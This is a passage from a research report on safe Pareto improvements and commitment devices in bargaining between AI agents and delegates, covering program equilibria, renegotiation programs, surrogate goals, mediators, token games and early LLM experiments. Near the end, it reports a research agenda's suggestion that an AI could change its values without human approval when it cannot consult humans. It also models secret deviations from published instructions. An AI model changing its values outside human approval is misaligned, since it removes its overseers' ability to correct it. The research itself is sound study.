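1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Each FairBot will find it, conclude that the other cooperates, and cooperate. So S is true.
2. The proof system in which the programs search can itself carry out step 1. It therefore proves the statement "if S is provable, then S".
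3. Löb's theorem says that a system which proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S.
4. So a proof of S exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

A real program cannot search for ever. Andrew Critch (2019) addressed this with a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) compares FairBot with several similar programs. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Another, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent would very probably defect against a program that always defects. Because of this extra condition, PrudentBot defects against an opponent that cooperates with everybody, while FairBot cooperates with it.

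The parliaments would face the same choice. Under a test of text, the instructions of a country that refrains unconditionally don't match Aliceland's, so Alice invades and Aliceland gets 5. Under a FairBot-style test, Alice can prove that this neighbour will have no army, so she leaves hers at home and Aliceland gets about 1. Testing behaviour thus protects a well-meaning but careless neighbour, but Aliceland gets about 4 less. With a PrudentBot-style test, Aliceland could still get 5. The tests differ in this way only if one of the parliaments would refrain unconditionally.

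Proofs only work on instructions written with mathematical precision. Proofs could work for software agents under smart contracts, but hardly for a contract with a human commission. A proof search with a time limit can also miss a proof that exists, and the parliaments then suffer the consequences of a failed match as before.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) goes back to running the opponent's program and uses a random draw to avoid the endless loop. His *ε-grounded FairBot* cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move.

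When two such programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after 1/ε levels on average, or about 100 when ε = 0.01. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies the one it ran, so both players cooperate.

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability x. The grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. With the payoffs used for the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the opponent's expected payoff is

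2 − x + 2(ε + (1 − ε)x) = 2 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

This rises with x whenever ε is below 1/2, so the opponent does best by always cooperating.

Grounded programs can also cooperate with programs that work differently. Suppose an ε-grounded FairBot meets a proof-based FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. If it finds a proof, it cooperates, and the grounded FairBot then cooperates whether it stops early or copies its opponent's move. By the same steps as before, Löb's theorem shows that the proof exists. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against both.

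Copying the other player's last move is a familiar strategy in repeated games, called tit for tat, and each level of simulation resembles a round. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* makes this connection precise for a wider family of programs, in which each player draws a random limit on how many simulations may be nested. Part of the argument translates an equilibrium between such programs into an equilibrium of a corresponding game, so if no player can gain by submitting a different program, no player can gain by changing strategy in that game.

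Grounding has a bigger downside in the Demand Game. Aliceland's program would order restraint with probability ε. Otherwise, it would run Bobbesia's program and order restraint if that program orders Bob to play the refraining game, and DM if it doesn't. It needs to predict only which game Bob is ordered to play, not what Bob himself will do. The order given with probability ε has to be restraint. If it were DM, each program in the chain of simulations would order DM in response, and two such programs would always go to war.

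If Bobbesia orders "always RM", it meets an unarmed neighbour with probability ε and an invader otherwise, so it gets 5ε on average. If it expects complying to be worth 1, neither deviating nor randomising between the two is better as long as ε is below 1/5. But if it expects only 0.3, ε must be below 0.06, and if it is sure that Bob will always give way, any ε above zero makes deviating better. Deviating can pay because the neighbour may stop whatever Bobbesia's instructions say. With a comparison of texts, deviating never pays, whatever Bobbesia expects.

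Oesterheld and Conitzer say they could have used proofs or grounded simulation to put SPIs into practice, but chose to compare texts because that is the simplest method. That is sensible for a theorem, but if two parliaments cannot agree on a text in advance, I expect a test of behaviour to fail less often. Avoiding failure is the most important consideration when a failed match means war.

### Matching demands

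The tests so far ask Bobbesia to give up its army on Aliceland's terms. Renegotiation programs ask for less, since each country may keep whatever default program it likes. In pseudocode, DiGiovanni and colleagues' first algorithm is:

```
if the opponent's program is also a renegotiation program:
    a = what the two default programs do against each other
    if both players' rules replace a with the same outcome:
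        play this player's part of that outcome
    else:
        play this player's part of a
else:
    run the default program against the opponent's program
```

The first line still tests text, since a program has to detect that the other follows this template. But the default programs inside the template can differ completely. The rules can differ too, as long as they agree on the case that arises.

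In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, two agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of an AI system that will succeed them. By default, A demands a 50% share no matter what, while B demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. The renegotiating versions of A and B make the same demands, but if the other side also renegotiates and the demands clash, each proposes that both attempt a takeover without any doomsday device. The proposals match, so A and B still fight, but less destructively. Neither has to lower its demand or agree on what would be fair.

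### What renegotiation guarantees

The two rules must specify the same outcome, so the players could now disagree about which one to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues' second algorithm therefore lets each player name a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a *selection function* fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that no player can improve on without making another worse off. Otherwise, the defaults stand.

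In their example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0 to each. The first person can accept Slot 1 and every outcome that is worse than Slot 1 for both people. If the second person is accommodating, they meet in Slot 1. Otherwise, they may still both accept some smaller improvement.

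Each set can also depend on the other player's set. Without this dependence, adding Slot 3 to the list might help against a stubborn opponent but hurt against an accommodating one, if the selection function then picked Slot 3 instead of something better.

The paper's main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees everyone at least their *Pareto meet minimum*. This is the lowest payoff a player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the scheduling example it is 1 for each person, so they at least don't miss each other.

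In the full Demand Game the guarantee is worthless because the minimum is −5. An armed country's invasion of an unarmed one counts as efficient, since no other outcome gives the invader 5 and the victim more than −5. Among the four outcomes in which both countries are armed, the lowest efficient payoff is 0, which a country gets by giving way. For these outcomes, the theorem rules out an average below 0, whereas war would have given −3. This guarantee is still well short of the 1 that joint restraint gives in the mixed equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that in games of mixed motives there are always beliefs under which players fail to improve on the minimum.

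The theorem depends on what players believe about each other. As with the simpler programs, they must be certain that nobody will punish them merely for being willing to renegotiate. They must also be certain that the opponent will not accept less in response if they add particular fallback outcomes to their set. The permitted additions raise the opponent's payoff at most to its minimum, or leave it unchanged if it was already higher. The argument is that an opponent has nothing to gain by punishing such an offer.

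### An offer without a condition

This second belief turned out to be hard to justify. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, which credits the point to Lukas Finnveden, the second algorithm offers the fallback to anyone who uses a program of the same general type, however hard that program bargains, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder.

In the scheduling example, an unconditional fallback meant to soften a failed negotiation makes failure more likely. Suppose the second person can accept a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each person on average, or insist on Slot 2, worth 3 to him. He thinks the first person would certainly accept the coin toss and would give in to his insistence with probability h. If a failed negotiation means no meeting, insisting is worth 3h, so he insists only if h is above 2/3. If the first person's program instead falls back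 on Slot 3, worth 1 to him, however he negotiated, insisting is worth 3h + (1 − h) = 1 + 2h, so he insists whenever h is above 1/2.

Aliceland made the same mistake when it gave up its army regardless of what Bobbesia did. The agenda proposes the same repair here, which is that the program should offer the fallback only if the opponent bargains no harder than he would have without the offer. An opponent who insists on Slot 2 because of the fallback then loses it, and his threshold returns to 2/3. The agenda calls this repair apparently straightforward but says its formal details still need checking. For now, the theorem holds under its stated assumptions, but the justification for one of them is incomplete.

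### Demands that stay the same

Bobbesia has a similar worry about joining at all. Suppose both countries use programs that replace war with peace between armed countries, worth 1 to each. Aliceland then no longer loses anything from a clash. Its default program gets 1 from DM if Bobbesia's also demands the desert and 2 if it doesn't, compared with 0 and 1 from RM. Since DM is better in both cases, Aliceland would like to demand the desert every time.

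If both countries' defaults demand the desert a quarter of the time, joining is worth 1 to Bobbesia and staying out is worth 0.75. But suppose Aliceland demands the desert more often because Bobbesia has joined, with probability a. Bobbesia's payoff from joining is then 1.25 − a. If a is above 1/2, Bobbesia would have done better to stay out, and if Aliceland always demands the desert, joining gives Bobbesia only 0.25.

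Joining can protect Bobbesia only if Aliceland demands exactly what it would have demanded if Bobbesia had not joined. The agenda calls this condition *participation independence*. When it holds, joining cannot weaken Bobbesia's position, because it changes only what follows a clash. In the example of the successor's values, A demands 50% and B demands 80% whether or not the other renegotiates. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, the condition holds automatically, because the players choose their programs independently and a renegotiation program makes the same demands as its default.

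It does not protect a country from opponents who stay out. These opponents might demand more from anyone known to renegotiate. The agenda suggests they might rely on such a crude signal partly because a player who responds to every detail of an opponent's strategy may be easier to exploit.

Some researchers want a stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, under which a player demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. The agenda describes an agent who demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other joins, but would have demanded 50% had it known that the other would stay out. This agent satisfies the first condition but violates the stricter one. If it meets an outsider who demands 45%, their demands clash, although 50% would have left room for both. The agenda leaves open whether opponents have good reason to insist on the stricter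 condition.

### Surrogate goals

It is hard to show an opponent what one would have demanded in other circumstances. A surrogate goal, which draws threats away from what really matters, might make this unnecessary. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests choosing a goal that is otherwise "meaningless".

For example, suppose a criminal threatens to burn down a merchant's warehouse unless the merchant pays. Burning it would cost the criminal 10. The merchant hands the negotiations to an agent who dreads losing a certain worthless tree as much as losing the warehouse. Felling the tree would cost the criminal 9. The agent is equally likely to pay under either threat, so the criminal does better to threaten the tree, because he loses less if he has to carry out the threat. If the agent refuses, the merchant loses only the worthless tree.

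The agent has to give in to both threats equally often. If the threat to the tree worked less often, the criminal would go back to threatening the warehouse, and if it worked more often, the merchant would pay more than before. The agenda calls this property *concession equivalence* and also allows for a larger difference in cost, to compensate the criminal for the risk that the agent does not really care about the tree. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* names private information as one of two main obstacles, since neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the two threats are to the other.

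The agenda compares the Demand Game to a case where both sides have a surrogate goal, with the meeting of the two leaders playing the role of the tree.

A surrogate goal might also replace the test of demands. If Aliceland hands all its bargaining to an Alice who truly dreads a meeting of leaders, Bobbesia may only need to verify what she wants, and can infer from this that she will not raise her demands. The agenda presents this as a question for research. The order of events would matter, because a parliament that fixes its demands before giving Alice her new preferences does so knowing that a clash will be harmless. If Alice gets her preferences first, whoever sets the demands has reason to fear a clash.

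### Why compare with the default?

An SPI is better than the default instruction, but a parliament can choose other instructions too. The agenda discusses a post in which Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for SPIs. Even if the refraining instruction is better than the default however the commissions play, a third instruction might be better still for Aliceland. One candidate is "Always DM", which earns 2 if Bobbesia gives way.

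One reply is to look for changes that improve on every program a player might choose, so that no default has special status. DiGiovanni and colleagues do this, and under their approach a parliament that prefers "always DM" can make it the default inside a renegotiation program.

Oesterheld suggests splitting the decision in two. The player first adopts the surrogate goal, then decides on other commitments with that goal in place. "Always DM" would then no longer compete with the surrogate goal, because they belong to different decisions. This helps only if the player doesn't anticipate adopting the surrogate goal while making other decisions. Oesterheld sees a problem if someone who plans to give an AI system surrogate goals in twenty years lets that plan change many of their choices in the meantime.

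### Choosing between improvements

Two parliaments that both want an SPI may still want different ones, as in the variant of the Demand Game with the further action DL′. Suppose that if both countries choose DL′, Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0. If the commissions play the mixed equilibrium, the choice matters only in the one case in sixteen where both make a claim:

| Instructions | Aliceland's expected payoff | Bobbesia's expected payoff |
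|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SPI with DL | 1 | 1 |
| SPI with DL′ | 1.0625 | 0.9375 |

Bobbesia prefers the first SPI, but it gains three times as much by accepting the second as it could further gain by getting the first instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly point out that a player can instruct its representative to go along with whichever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible, and still expect to gain. The instruction must also specify what happens if both sides are this accommodating, which they consider a smaller problem. They add that in a symmetric game, the players might naturally settle on a symmetric SPI, which here would be the one with DL.

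The temptation to insist depends on the fallback. Suppose Bobbesia insists on its preferred SPI and thinks that Aliceland will accept it with probability s. If both insist, the fallback applies. If the fallback is the default, insisting is worth s + 0.75(1 − s), which beats accepting the other SPI only if s is above 3/4. If the fallback is DM, insisting is worth s − 3(1 − s), which beats accepting only if s is above 0.98. A harsh fallback therefore discourages insisting, but if both parliaments insist anyway, they go to war over a difference of 1/16 in payoff.

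## Whether instructions can be seen and enforced

Even a well-chosen condition deters Bobbesia only if Alice learns of a deviation before she moves. The instructions she reads must also be the ones Bob will follow. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume both by making instructions public and binding, but governments and companies often keep their agents' instructions secret or change them later.

The payoffs of the Demand Game show how reliable detection has to be. (This calculation is this report's own, as are the other figures for Aliceland and Bobbesia below.) Suppose Aliceland gives the conditional instruction with DM as the fallback. Bobbesia orders Bob to play RM but publishes a matching text, and Aliceland notices the deception with probability q. If Aliceland notices, Alice invades and Bobbesia gets 0. If not, Alice leaves her army at home and Bobbesia gets 5. On average, Bobbesia gets

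q × 0 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5(1 − q).

No other deviation does better, because RM is a best reply to an invasion and earns the full 5 against an unarmed neighbour. Complying is worth 1 if the commissions play the mixed equilibrium, so the instruction deters Bobbesia only if 5(1 − q) is at most 1, that is, if q is at least 0.8.

The threshold depends on what Bobbesia expects from complying. If it is sure of winning the desert, it expects 2, and q = 0.6 is enough. If it expects only 0.3, q must be at least 0.94. A milder fallback also requires better detection, because a deviator loses less when caught. If the fallback is DM half the time and RM otherwise, the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. If the fallback is the default instruction and Alice is responsive, no q is high enough, since "always DM" earns Bobbesia 2 even when Aliceland notices.

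Detection after the armies have moved is too late for Alice, but a court might still fine Bobbesia. If the court discovers the deviation with probability q and the fine reduces Bobbesia's payoff by F, in the table's units, deviating is worth 5 − qF. To deter deviation, F must be at least 4/q, which is 4 if discovery is certain and 8 if q is 1/2. Late detection can therefore deter deviation if somebody can collect the fine.

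### Secret contracts

In the extreme case, outsiders never see an agent's contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that such a contract cannot commit anyone if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, explain Katz's result as showing that secret delegation then leaves the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged.

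In the Demand Game, Bobbesia cannot reward Aliceland for restraint if it cannot see Alice's orders. Aliceland then does best to give whatever order suits its expectations about Bob, and raising an army gains it at least 3 whatever Bob does. Both countries are armed in every equilibrium, so secret instructions cannot lead to joint restraint. The commissions also share their countries' goals, so there is no agency problem for their contracts to solve.

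Katz adds that his conditions typically fail in practice. When they fail, contract terms meant only to address incentives or risk can also commit the agent. Suppose a manager dislikes risk, so the owner pays him mostly a fixed salary. Because the owner had her own reasons for these terms, a rival who has never seen the contract might still guess them and expect a less aggressive manager.

Outsiders may also see that a player has hired an agent without seeing the contract. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, Player 1 proposes a split of $6, either $5 for himself and $1 for Player 2 or the reverse. If Player 2 rejects the offer, both get nothing. She would accept $1, so he offers $1. But she can pay an agent to answer for her. A tough contract rewards the agent for rejecting $1 or accepting $5, while a weak contract rewards the agent for accepting either offer. If Player 1 could read a tough contract,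 he would offer $5.

Suppose he can see whether she has hired an agent but not the agent's contract. In one kind of equilibrium, she doesn't hire an agent because he would suspect a weak contract and make the low offer. He is willing to make that offer if he thinks the contract is weak with probability at least 1/5. At 1/5, the low offer earns him 5 × 1/5 = 1 on average, the same as the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider this suspicion unreasonable because she would hardly pay an agent to accept an offer she would have accepted herself. In their view, he should infer that the contract is tough.

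They extend the argument to a broad class of games in which players move in turn and only one side can hire an agent. It holds only if hiring is cheap, the principal and agent cannot renegotiate, and the better outcome is already a Nash equilibrium of the game without agents. Secret delegation can thus make a hard demand of Schelling's kind more credible, but it is unlikely to bring about joint disarmament, which is not an equilibrium of the Demand Game.

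Publishing the contract doesn't solve the problem if the parties can rewrite it in private. Aliceland could announce the refraining instruction and then secretly tell Alice to raise an army. Alice would agree because she shares her country's goals. Aliceland would then get 5 against an unarmed Bobbesia, instead of at most 2. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* therefore describes an agent as a commitment device when its instruction is irreversible.

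Public contracts sometimes commit players even when they can always renegotiate in secret. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study two agents with private information who play on behalf of two principals. Whether an announced contract has any effect depends on whether one agent doing more makes the other want to do more, and on how the opponent's actions directly affect each principal's welfare.

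### Two demands for 60%

Binding instructions create a different problem if each side needs time to verify the other's commitment. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, though neither wants a clash. Suppose verification takes three days. The first AI locks in its demand on Monday. On Tuesday the second still sees no commitment, so it locks in its own demand. By Friday both know that the demands add up to 120%, but neither can change its successor's instructions.

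The demands clash whenever the second AI commits before it has verified the first one's commitment. If each commits at a random moment within the same ten days and verification takes one day, the probability of a clash is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. But the timing would probably not be random, because an AI whose demand becomes visible first can expect the other to settle for 40%. Each therefore has a reason to hurry, and a clash becomes more likely the closer together they commit.

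Better transparency only partly helps. If AIs can inspect each other's decision procedures, they can verify cooperative commitments. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that such inspection also makes aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

Promising to back down may not resolve incompatible demands. Suppose each AI could demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment, in which case it would accept 40%. An opponent who knows this can lock in an unconditional demand for 60% and be sure of getting it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda explains that an AI that foresees this may keep its own demand unconditional. If both AIs reason this way, their demands remain incompatible.

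This objection applies to instructions that make Aliceland softer because Bobbesia has become harder. For example, if Alice's instruction is "Play DM, but play RM if Bob has orders to play DM", Bobbesia can order "always DM" and get 2. A conditional instruction that falls back on the default has the same weakness if Alice is responsive. The objection doesn't apply if the fallback is DM, because a harder order from Bobbesia then leads to an invasion. It also doesn't apply directly to a renegotiation program that keeps its demand and changes only how the two sides fight after a clash, as long as the other side must accept the same change.

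Delay is also less of a problem with matching instructions. Two parliaments can write them on the same day without seeing each other's text, because the commissions compare the texts when they act. Delay does harm only if the commissions have to act before they finish comparing them, in which case they treat a true match as a failure and both invade.

It is less clear what happens to SPIs when one side commits first. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's results on renegotiation assume that players choose their programs independently. The agenda reports unpublished work in which the core of the argument seems to hold without this assumption, though the details still need checking. If SPIs are harder to reach when one side commits first, a party that waits too long could lose the chance to reach one.

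A party can also commit too early and too rigidly. The agenda describes a case where developers forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

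### Contracts and mediators

The parliaments can avoid some of these difficulties by committing together. If a contract takes effect only when both have signed, Aliceland is not bound while Bobbesia decides, and it keeps its army if Bobbesia never signs.

Bobbesia can still refuse to sign and instead order "always DM", and a responsive Alice would give way. The contract therefore needs a companion order for Alice to follow if Bobbesia doesn't sign, such as playing DM.

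Both tasks can be given to a *mediator*, a trusted party that follows a rule announced in advance and offers to play for anyone who hands over the decision. Players remain free to act for themselves. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, use mediators to reach outcomes that are stable even against groups of players who deviate together. In the Demand Game, the mediator could have the commissions play the refraining game if both countries signed up. If only Aliceland did, the mediator would invade on its behalf. Bobbesia would then get at most 0 by not signing up, as it does against the conditional instruction, but nobody would have to compare two texts.

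Such a mediator can harm the players who use it when others stay out. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, imagine a restaurant booking platform that punishes one customer for choosing his own table. It sends everyone else to the same restaurant, which spoils their evening too. Signing up is therefore a considerable risk for a player who isn't sure that all the others will.

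Their alternative, the *Pareto mediator*, lets each player submit an action and say whether the mediator may change it. It does not punish anyone. With two players, it changes the actions only if both agree, and then it chooses the outcome with the highest total payoff that leaves neither worse off than the submitted actions would. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. If both submit "defect" and allow changes, they end up cooperating, and neither can gain by switching. McAleer and colleagues prove that in two-player games, submitting an action to the mediator is never worse than playing the same action directly.

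The words "the same action" matter in the Demand Game because the mediator can change which actions the countries submit. Suppose both countries allow changes and the mediator replaces war with peace. A clash then no longer leads to war, so both countries submit DM and each gets 1. Neither is worse off than if the submitted actions had been played, but a country that would have won the desert without the mediator gets 1 instead of 2. The Pareto mediator is therefore not an SPI on default play unless something keeps the demands the same as they would be without it.

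### Promises that others can check afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for SPIs that need less transparency. They consider *ex post verifiable* commitments, which others can check by watching how the game was played. Courts and people who care about a player's reputation can act on what they observed, even if they know nothing about how the player made the decision. The workshop version of the paper notes that most earlier research on commitment also concerns such promises.

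Observers can verify only part of the refraining instruction. They can see whether a country has raised an army, but to check whether Bob follows the order to treat a meeting of the two leaders as if it were worth −3, they would have to know what he was trying to achieve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this degree of transparency is sometimes possible but seems unattainable when the people with something at stake make the decision in their own minds.

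Suppose Bobbesia keeps its army at home but secretly has Bob pursue the true payoffs. DL then dominates RL for him, so he always sends the leader. If Alice follows her orders and plays the mixed equilibrium, she sends her leader a quarter of the time. On average, Bobbesia gets 1 × 1/4 + 2 × 3/4 = 1.75 and Aliceland gets 0.25. A single game would not reveal the deception, since an honest Bob might also have sent the leader. This deception is much less dangerous than a hidden army, which would leave Aliceland with −5.

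Promises to give up actions are easier to check. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a contract lawyer negotiating with a layman. Each makes a low, medium or high demand. The lawyer can also hide loopholes in the fine print, and the layman can insist on a simple contract to limit the damage. By default the lawyer uses loopholes and the layman insists on simplicity. The lawyer's payoff comes first:

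| Lawyer's demand | Layman: low | Layman: medium | Layman: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 6 |
| **Medium** | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **High** | 6, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the lawyer publicly promises not to use loopholes, the layman no longer needs a simple contract, and a more flexible one raises every payoff in the table by 1. The two still have to settle their demands in the same game, but with higher payoffs. Anyone can read the finished contract to see whether the lawyer kept the promise. The example has a small flaw, because with the published payoffs the layman does equally well from either type of contract once the loopholes are gone, so he needs some slight further reason to accept the flexible one.

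Aliceland and Bobbesia cannot copy the lawyer, because a country that gave up its army without altered payoffs would lose its chance of winning the desert. Finding a suitable promise in a large game can also be slow, since deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

### The Seaway Dispute

A *token game* lets players change the stakes without giving anyone false payoffs. The players first play a game that means nothing in itself, for example by writing words on slips of paper and turning them over together. They have promised beforehand what they will do in the real game for each combination of words. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with two countries disputing a newly ice-free seaway.

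Each country claims either the full seaway (F) or only the disputed part (P), and backs its claim with its navy (N) or just an announcement (A). FN, for example, means claiming the full seaway with the navy. If both countries make the same claim, they get these payoffs:

| Claim | Both announce | Only the first sends its navy | Only the second sends its navy | Both send their navies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
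| **Both claim the full seaway** | 2, 2 | 8, −1 | −1, 8 | −50, −50 |
| **Both claim the disputed part** | 2, 2 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | −10, −10 |

If only one country claims everything, it provokes international outrage and gets −10, while the other gets 10. Announcing a claim to only the disputed part (PA) strictly dominates claiming everything, whether by announcement (FA) or with the navy (FN). By default, then, both countries claim only the disputed part, and their choice between navy and announcement is a game of Chicken. As in the Demand Game, no fixed division can satisfy both countries if each expects to win.

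They can agree on a token game that turns a default payoff of v into 0.6v + 2. For example, a victory stays at 5, while the loser's 0 becomes 2. The last column shows how the countries produce the new payoffs, using a random draw that both can watch:

| Words on the slips | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce, Announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | PA–PA with probability 0.2, FN–FA and FA–FN with 0.4 each |
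| Navy, Announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | FN–FA with probability 2/3, FA–FN with 1/3 |
| Announce, Navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | FN–FA with probability 1/3, FA–FN with 2/3 |
| Navy, Navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | PA–PA or PN–PN with probability 1/2 each |

In the second row, the first country gets 8 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 5 on average and the second gets −1 × 2/3 + 8 × 1/3 = 2. The token game is isomorphic to the default game, so the countries should play it in the matching way, and each payoff is at least as high as its default counterpart. In the mixed equilibrium of the default game, each country chooses its navy with probability 3/13 and has an expected payoff of about 1.54. In the token game, the expected payoff is about 2.92.

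However, the countries have to fight half the time when both slips contain the word "Navy". In the Demand Game, a false payoff was enough to keep the commissions cautious. A token game has no false payoffs, so the players must lose something real when they clash.

Others can check the slips, the draw and the movements of the fleets, but checking alone doesn't make a country keep the agreement. Suppose the draw requires the second country to announce a full claim while the first sends its navy to take everything. The second would get −1 by complying, but it could get 10 by claiming only the disputed part. The penalty for breaking the agreement must therefore lower its payoff by at least 11.

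Token games cannot help Aliceland and Bobbesia, even though the Demand Game was the first example of an SPI. A token game must multiply each country's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant. No outcome of the Demand Game gives the two countries more than 2 in total, so the token game cannot improve (2, 0) or (0, 2). It must therefore leave 0 at 0 and 2 at 2, which is possible only if it multiplies by 1 and adds 0, so war stays at −3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove more generally that, for two players, if default play can end in two or more different payoff pairs that nobody can improve on, no token game of this type is an SPI.

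A third approach, *default-conditional* commitment, works whenever default play might end in an outcome that the players could jointly improve on. Each player credibly reveals what they would have done by default, and all players then act on this information as they promised beforehand. For example, the parliaments might have both commissions seal their chosen actions in envelopes. If both envelopes contain DM, the countries keep the peace. Otherwise, the commissions carry out the actions they chose.

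But a commission that knows about the agreement has reason to write DM every time, as with the Pareto mediator, so the players must be able to show what they would have done without the agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a strong assumption and give examples in which something outside the agreement determines what a player would have done. A player might be known to copy a public figure, or to follow the advice of a paper that has not yet been published.

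### Adding payments

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players combine a token game with payments to each other. Their first example is a game of Chicken in which Player 2 can also concede. Conceding gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing, whatever Player 1 does. Swerving is always better for Player 2, so by default he never concedes. With payments, the outcome becomes useful because its total of 8 is the highest in the game. The new payoffs are 0.5v + 2.5:

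| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays him 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays him 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays him 4 |
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, both swerve with 7/12 |

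Payments can help even when dominance rules out no actions. In an asymmetric game of Chicken, Player 1 gets 6 and Player 2 gets 1 if only Player 1 dares, while Player 1 gets 1 and Player 2 gets 5 if only Player 2 dares. A token game can improve the second outcome to (2, 5) by having Player 1 dare alone and then pay 4 of the 6 points to Player 2. Player 1 gains a point compared with the second outcome, and Player 2 gets the same 5.

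These examples assume that players can transfer payoffs without loss, that a point is worth the same to whoever holds it, and that nobody runs out of money. This is reasonable for two firms that care about profit but less so for two countries at war. Payments between Aliceland and Bobbesia would not help anyway, because their payoffs already add up to the maximum of 2 in every default outcome except war, and each country's payoff varies across those outcomes.

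Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that players sell an outside investor a claim on the value they would otherwise have destroyed. The parliaments could agree always to keep the peace and to settle the desert with payments. If their tokens clash, each country gets 1 from peace and pays 4 to the investor, which leaves it with −3, the same as war. The investor buys this claim before the tokens are played. If he expects the mixed equilibrium, he collects 8 with probability 1/16, so he is willing to pay 0.5. Each country receives half of this, which raises its expected payoff from 0.75 to 1, the same as from joint restraint. The commissions don't have to be given false payoffs, because a clash now costs their countries real money.

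The investor must estimate the probability of a clash, but the parliaments need not. Any investor who thinks a clash is possible should pay something. The price must not affect how the countries play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding it until the game is over. The investor must also have no way to influence the commissions, since he profits if they clash.

### Before anyone signs

Joint commitment removes the Prisoner's Dilemma between instructions by assumption. If a promise takes effect only when both countries have made it, neither can end up disarming alone. The countries still have to choose an agreement, and several may be available. In the Seaway Dispute, another token game multiplies both countries' payoffs by 0.8, then adds 2 for the first country and 1 for the second. In the mixed equilibrium, the first country expects about 3.23 from this game and the second about 2.23.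 Both do better than the default of 1.54, but the second country prefers the original token game, which is worth 2.92 to each.

The countries must also come to the talks without earlier commitments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld state this requirement for the scheme with an investor, because players could otherwise raise the price of the claim by committing to strategies that make a bad outcome more likely. Their other agreements face a similar problem. If the first country in the Seaway Dispute can visibly bind its navy to occupy the disputed part before the talks begin, the second country's best response is to make only an announcement. The first then gets 5 for certain, more than the 2.92 it would expect from the token game. The second country can reason in the same way, and if both bind their navies before seeing what the other has done, they go to war and each gets −10.

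## What experiments show

The argument so far for making Aliceland's restraint conditional rests on payoffs and proofs. Experiments can test whether players who hold back unconditionally lose out in practice, and whether players write and follow instructions that depend on the other side's. Economists have studied delegation in the laboratory with people, but the experiments described here use language models, which can both write the instructions and act as representatives. None of these experiments uses the Demand Game. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) know of no experiments on surrogate goals or SPIs before those in their paper, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*.

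### Cooperating without protection

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four *social dilemmas*, games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a partner who can keep the returns, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which whoever names the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They rely on averages because three runs are too few to support strong conclusions about any one combination.

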